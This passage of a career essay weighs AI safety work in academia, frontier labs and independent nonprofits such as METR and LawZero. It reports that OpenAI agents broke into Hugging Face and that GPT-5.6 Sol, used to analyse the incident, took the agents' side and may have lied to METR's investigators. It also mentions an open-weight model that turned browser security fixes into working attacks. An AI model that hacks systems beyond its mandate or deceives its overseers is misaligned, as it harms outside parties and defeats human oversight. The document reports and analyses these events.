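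A typical academic therefore has enough compute to run a typical published study. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people only publish studies they had the compute to run, and four new chips can do far more than four old ones. The same research found that more compute seemed to help papers get cited, although some highly cited papers came from institutions with little compute.

Conditions also differ greatly between universities. David Krueger received a $200,000 grant in 2021 to buy more GPUs for the group he was setting up at Cambridge, which had fewer than two per member and none of the latest kind, according to the grant's page, *David Krueger*. In the United States, the best-funded computing departments have pulled further ahead. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the research spending needed to be in the top tenth rose from $28.5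 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the bottom quarter hardly changed. The National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26%.

Public computing schemes help somewhat. A pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers and teachers access to computing, supported about 900 teams in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. But the award that funds ACCESS, an older scheme that allocates time on research computers, ends in 2027. Allen and Taufer also found that researchers at the most research-intensive universities had used about three-quarters of the computing time on such national resources. The biggest new public machines belong to national laboratories. One planned for Argonne will have 100,000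 GPUs, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

### Open-weight models instead of lab access

Academics can avoid much of the cost of training by studying models that companies give away. This was already common before ChatGPT. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 papers at NeurIPS 2019 that studied Google's free language model BERT or its relatives, and 65 at NeurIPS 2021. Anyone with enough chips can now study far stronger free models.

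How well this works depends on how far the free models trail the best ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of reports by a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag in hacking ability was six to seven months as of October 2026. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen.

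A lag of that size rules out few research questions. Open-weight models are already capable enough to be dangerous, so academics can study dangerous abilities directly. Epoch AI reported in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. The lag matters more to researchers who want to catch a new kind of misbehaviour when it first appears, or to change how a company trains its next model. It matters more as progress speeds up, because six months then covers a larger jump in ability.

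Working at a lab doesn't guarantee better access to models. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, but some lab employees say they have little more access than academics. Rowan Zellers, who turned down several faculty offers, explained in *Why I chose OpenAI over academia* that OpenAI seemed the best place to pursue the work he cared about. A researcher facing a similar choice would benefit from asking what the particular team can use.

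### How much time is left

Krueger listed timelines first among the factors in choosing between academia and industry. He thought academia was clearly better if advanced AI was still five to ten years away, so choosing industry because of timelines required a lot of confidence that AI would arrive very soon. When a commenter asked whether the range should be more like 10 to 15 years for someone only starting a PhD, he agreed.

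He also argued in 2022 that people shouldn't plan only for the date when they think AI is most likely to arrive. If it arrives very soon, there may be little anyone can do, and effort might achieve more in a future that leaves time for it. A commenter countered that if AI arrives late, many more people will have worked on safety by then, so each person's contribution will matter less. The commenter guessed that this makes work 20 times less valuable for each decade of delay, but that better chances of success double its value, leaving a tenfold loss. Another commenter preferred a figure of three to five.

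These figures allow a rough comparison of the two jobs, as an illustration and not an estimate of anyone's real impact. If a professor's own research over five years is worth 1, the same person's research at a lab is worth m. I assume that Krueger's trainees, ten at the university or three at the lab, all arrive in year five, and that each is worth d, the value of the professor's own research discounted for arriving late. The university job is then worth 1 + 10d and the lab job m + 3d, so the lab job is worth more if m is greater than 1 + 7d.

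| Loss of value for later work | Discount in year five (d) | Lab wins if m is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 |
| Threefold per decade | 0.58 | about 5 |
| Tenfold per decade | 0.32 | about 3.2 |
| Year five is too late | 0 | 1 |

Nobody has measured m. A lab offers more compute and a shorter path into products, but these would make someone five times as productive only on an unusual project. The assumption about trainees also favors universities. If only one in four would have stayed out of the field without the training, the threshold at a tenfold loss falls from 3.2 to about 1.6, which a good lab job could plausibly exceed. But the sum stops at year five and leaves out anyone the trainees later teach, which was an important part of Krueger's case.

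Forecasters disagree about which row applies. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They changed their forecast mainly because of an estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Someone who becomes a professor in autumn 2027 reaches year five in 2032, so on this view their trainees arrive about five years late and the last row is roughly right.

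The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take much longer. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That would give a new professor about eight years between the arrival of the first trainees and full automation, and even someone starting a PhD next year would have time to use the degree.

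Krueger's sense of urgency has grown. In a 2026 interview with the podcast For Humanity, he said the world had less than five years to change course. This is a deadline for political action, not a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, but it helps explain why he is campaigning this year instead of supervising new students.

### Training people when AI does the research

Automated research could make trainees less valuable long before AI can replace every researcher. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on failures that a benchmark can measure, and Hendrycks wanted to give academics similar problems. By the time a student has spent five years learning to improve a safety score, AI may be able to do that work in an afternoon.

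AI agents could make a small university group much more productive. A professor with a few students and a modest budget can now run experiments that once needed a team of engineers. This would narrow the gap in engineering staff with frontier labs, which Besiroglu and colleagues listed as one cause of the compute divide. It wouldn't close the gap in compute, because a lab can run far more agents and give each more chips.

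Human work should keep its value for longer in deciding which questions are worth asking, and in checking whether an AI system's safety research is sound when the system may have a stake in the result. The companies that sell these systems also have a stake, so some of the people who check should work elsewhere. A supervisor who expects rapid automation should therefore train students to find flaws in research and explain those flaws to the public, and should give students useful work in their first year.

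## The case for working at an independent nonprofit

People who prefer independent nonprofits usually point out that these organisations have no shareholders and no product to ship, so their staff lose nothing when a finding delays a model. Their researchers don't have to teach, and they can criticise any company by name. When they call a model safe, the public has more reason to believe them than to believe the firm selling it.

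Independent nonprofits do very different kinds of work. METR tests and investigates models that companies build. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build a different kind of AI system. The Center for AI Safety, under Hendrycks, combines research with training and political advocacy, while Krueger's Evitable focuses on campaigning. How independent they are also differs, since METR depends heavily on the labs' cooperation and LawZero on access to a lot of compute.

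### Why Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that every frontier lab spends too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He blames this competition more than any one company. That summer, agents at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic had avoided an incident that severe, but Benton thought this was partly luck.

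He would count it as a win if AI kept improving at today's pace instead of the much faster pace the companies want. He is optimistic that engineers can build the tools to enforce such a limit. He thinks political will is missing, as is legal cover for companies that might break antitrust law by agreeing to hold back together. He doubts that the political will can develop while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". A lab could lose control of its systems, or its AI could begin improving itself very quickly, without the public finding out.

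METR appeals to him as a way to show that independent checks are possible. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself. He also wants stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety plans, and outside checks that companies follow those plans.

Outsiders can see some of what happens at frontier AI labs. According to The Decoder, OpenAI disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face, and METR documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. But outsiders learned much of this because companies chose to tell them, which supports Benton's main point.

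Benton's argument holds even if lab safety research is useful, and he doesn't criticize the research his old team did. Evan Hubinger, who managed him at Anthropic, shares his fear of extinction and still works there. Benton's case is strongest for people who have worked at a lab, since they know what records to ask for. A new graduate would bring METR less of that knowledge.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

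METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a good test of how much an outside evaluator can learn. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's terms in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra of METR, joined under contract by Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August.

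| | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI | Any remit to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning | Direct access to OpenAI's systems; they had to request data |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that took part in the incident | The main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
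| People | Detailed conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | |
| Publication | The right to describe the general scope and terms | The final say over non-public information, which OpenAI could remove |

The agreement also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it had arisen in training. The day before, METR had published a proposal for such investigations that included both topics.

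The team got better access because they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, found by OpenAI in a search for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The team then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

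METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported that the team warned that relying on AI could weaken the findings. The transcripts OpenAI supplied were far too long for three people to read in six days, so OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. It made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators said they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

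OpenAI controlled what Wijk and colleagues could publish. Their private report to the company included more than 100 quotations from the models' reasoning, but they could publish only 30 and had to paraphrase some of the others. In return, they could say at the top of the public version whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, except where noted in the text.

METR's investigators also worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and admitted that this had influenced their drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the next incident, whereas an air accident investigator with legal powers can examine a crash without the airline's goodwill. METR's report is much better evidence than OpenAI's account alone would have been, but OpenAI had to agree to the investigation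 and could limit it.

Earlier evaluations also had limits. METR tested GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement and looked only at catastrophic risks from the model acting autonomously, not from deliberate misuse.

Outside evaluators may now be gaining more access to labs. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators in September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. If labs gave evaluators that much access, evaluators could see most of what a lab's safety researchers see, which would greatly weaken one of the best reasons to work at a lab. However, labs could withdraw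 this access, since they grant it voluntarily.

### Yoshua Bengio's appeal to lab staff

Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, addressed an open letter to lab researchers on October 8. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) begins with his admission that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT convinced him that AI was much further along than he had assumed.

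He concedes there are real reasons to stay, above all that lab staff have "vastly more information and resources than the public does". But he argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that America must build self-improving AI before China does. He also rejects each company's belief that it must get there first because only it would use such AI morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build it safely, and he doesn't expect enough regulation in time.

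No safety researcher who stayed appears to have published a detailed reply, but their reasons are fairly well known. Benton describes people who feel trapped between leaving the field to less conscientious rivals and taking part in enormous harm. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio had heard a similar argument from the companies, which believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good.

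Carlsmith gives a stronger answer, which is that one person can do good inside a harmful company. Bengio's letter doesn't refute this, because it is mostly about the companies' overall effect. The letter's argument is strongest against safety work that mainly makes a product easier to sell, and weakest against work such as looking for deception in models that outsiders can't study.

Replaceability supports Bengio's argument more than he claims. A lab can usually fill a vacancy on its safety team, so the value of leaving depends on whether the next job would have been harder to fill. Bengio says that LawZero and similar organisations lack people like his readers, which would make the move worthwhile, although he is recruiting for his own organisation. The reasoning weakens if many experienced researchers leave at once, because the lab couldn't easily replace them all.

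### LawZero and new designs

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI. Developers usually train a model to imitate human writing, then reward it for answers people like or for completing tasks. Yoshua Bengio fears that training for results gives models goals that nobody chose. A paper summarised on his website proposes a system that learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given the evidence. The training data would record the context of each statement. If a company says its drug works, for example, the system should learn that the company said so, without assuming that the drug works.

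Such a system could predict what an AI agent would do and what would follow, without favoring any particular outcome. Developers could use it as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the chance of harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that chance was too high. The paper gives a formal argument that this kind of predictor can be honest. But the argument concerns a system trained to approximate the correct probabilities, and LawZero has yet to show that it can get close enough with a large model.

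That will take far more money than most nonprofits have. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) to LawZero. Some reports left out the "up to" in LawZero's own announcement (LawZero, 2026). According to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (BetaKit, 2026), the money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. Bengio says there is a plan to raise billions more.

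LawZero has said it chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from market and government pressures, as BetaKit reported. Two governments now provide most of its known funding, and they have aims of their own. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero as a possible area for cooperation between the two countries, which wanted to build their own AI capacity and depend less on others for technology. This funding shouldn't stop LawZero from criticising OpenAI or Anthropic, but it could make it harder to criticise Canadian AI policy or to share a valuable result with a country its funders distrust. Bengio told Fortune that LawZero's board would help decide whom to work with and how to share the research, to keep the research from becoming "a tool of domination".

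Nonprofit status can also change. The Decoder reported that Bengio doubted companies such as OpenAI would keep to their original missions. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019, largely because it needed more money for compute than donors would give. LawZero also wants to train large models, so it could be tempted to create a for-profit arm too if public funding runs out.

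Other senior researchers are taking similar risks. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, announced in May 2026 that he planned to found an alignment nonprofit. Bengio has kept his professorship in Montreal while helping to run LawZero, an option that few junior researchers have.

### The Center for AI Safety and xAI

The Center for AI Safety does its own research, but much of its influence comes from helping or persuading other people. It has lent computing power to academics, taught courses and organised a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed, which Benton cites as evidence that fear of extinction isn't a fringe view inside the companies. An organisation with no products to sell was better placed to ask for those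 signatures than a lab, which would have found it awkward to ask its rivals.

The Center's affiliated advocacy group also co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans. The governor vetoed it in 2024. This sort of work suits people who think knowing how to make AI safe won't be enough unless somebody requires companies to do it.

In 2023 Hendrycks also became a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's frontier AI lab, for a salary of $1 and no shares. That arrangement removed the obvious financial motive for going easy on the company, but he still had to keep its secrets and had reason to stay on good enough terms to be heard.

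The difficulty became clear in July 2025, when xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report and researchers at rival labs criticised the company. Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He was in a position to know, but xAI had not yet published the results, so outsiders had to take his word. An unpaid or nearly unpaid adviser can give honest advice and may improve a company's decisions in ways nobody else sees, but the public can't use private advice as an outside check. METR's report on OpenAI was a better check, despite its limits, because readers could see much of the evidence and a list of what was missing.

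### Who pays, and their ties to the labs

There appears to be no current public breakdown of funding for all AI safety nonprofits, so it is hard to say exactly how concentrated the funding is. LawZero's first donors illustrate how few people can be behind several sources of money. Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero had raised $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith used to work. The Decoder also named Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both Skype and the Future of Life Institute.

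Some of these donors have also invested in the labs. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also invested in it. A nonprofit that wants to criticise Anthropic may therefore depend on people who helped finance the company. Anthropic's stock market listing could increase this dependence if employees who became rich from its shares give more money to safety work.

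These ties don't show that donors suppress criticism. Tallinn's money did not stop Bengio from urging Anthropic's staff to resign, and the Future of Life Institute publishes grades for Anthropic and its competitors. Donors probably have more influence over which projects start, because a researcher whose idea doesn't appeal to the main funders may never get the money to pursue it. Hendrycks's complaint about the fashion for mechanistic interpretability was partly about this.

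LawZero has since announced a grant from the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025) and a donation of computing resources from Nvidia (LawZero, 2026). Having more donors makes it easier to survive losing one, but Nvidia sells enormous numbers of chips to the frontier labs and so profits from the race that Bengio wants to slow.

Applicants can ask a nonprofit what share of its budget comes from its largest donor, how many months it could operate without that donor, and whether a lab can edit the nonprofit's reports. The answers matter more at a small organisation, where losing one grant can end a research programme. At METR, losing a lab's cooperation could do similar damage even if the donors kept paying.
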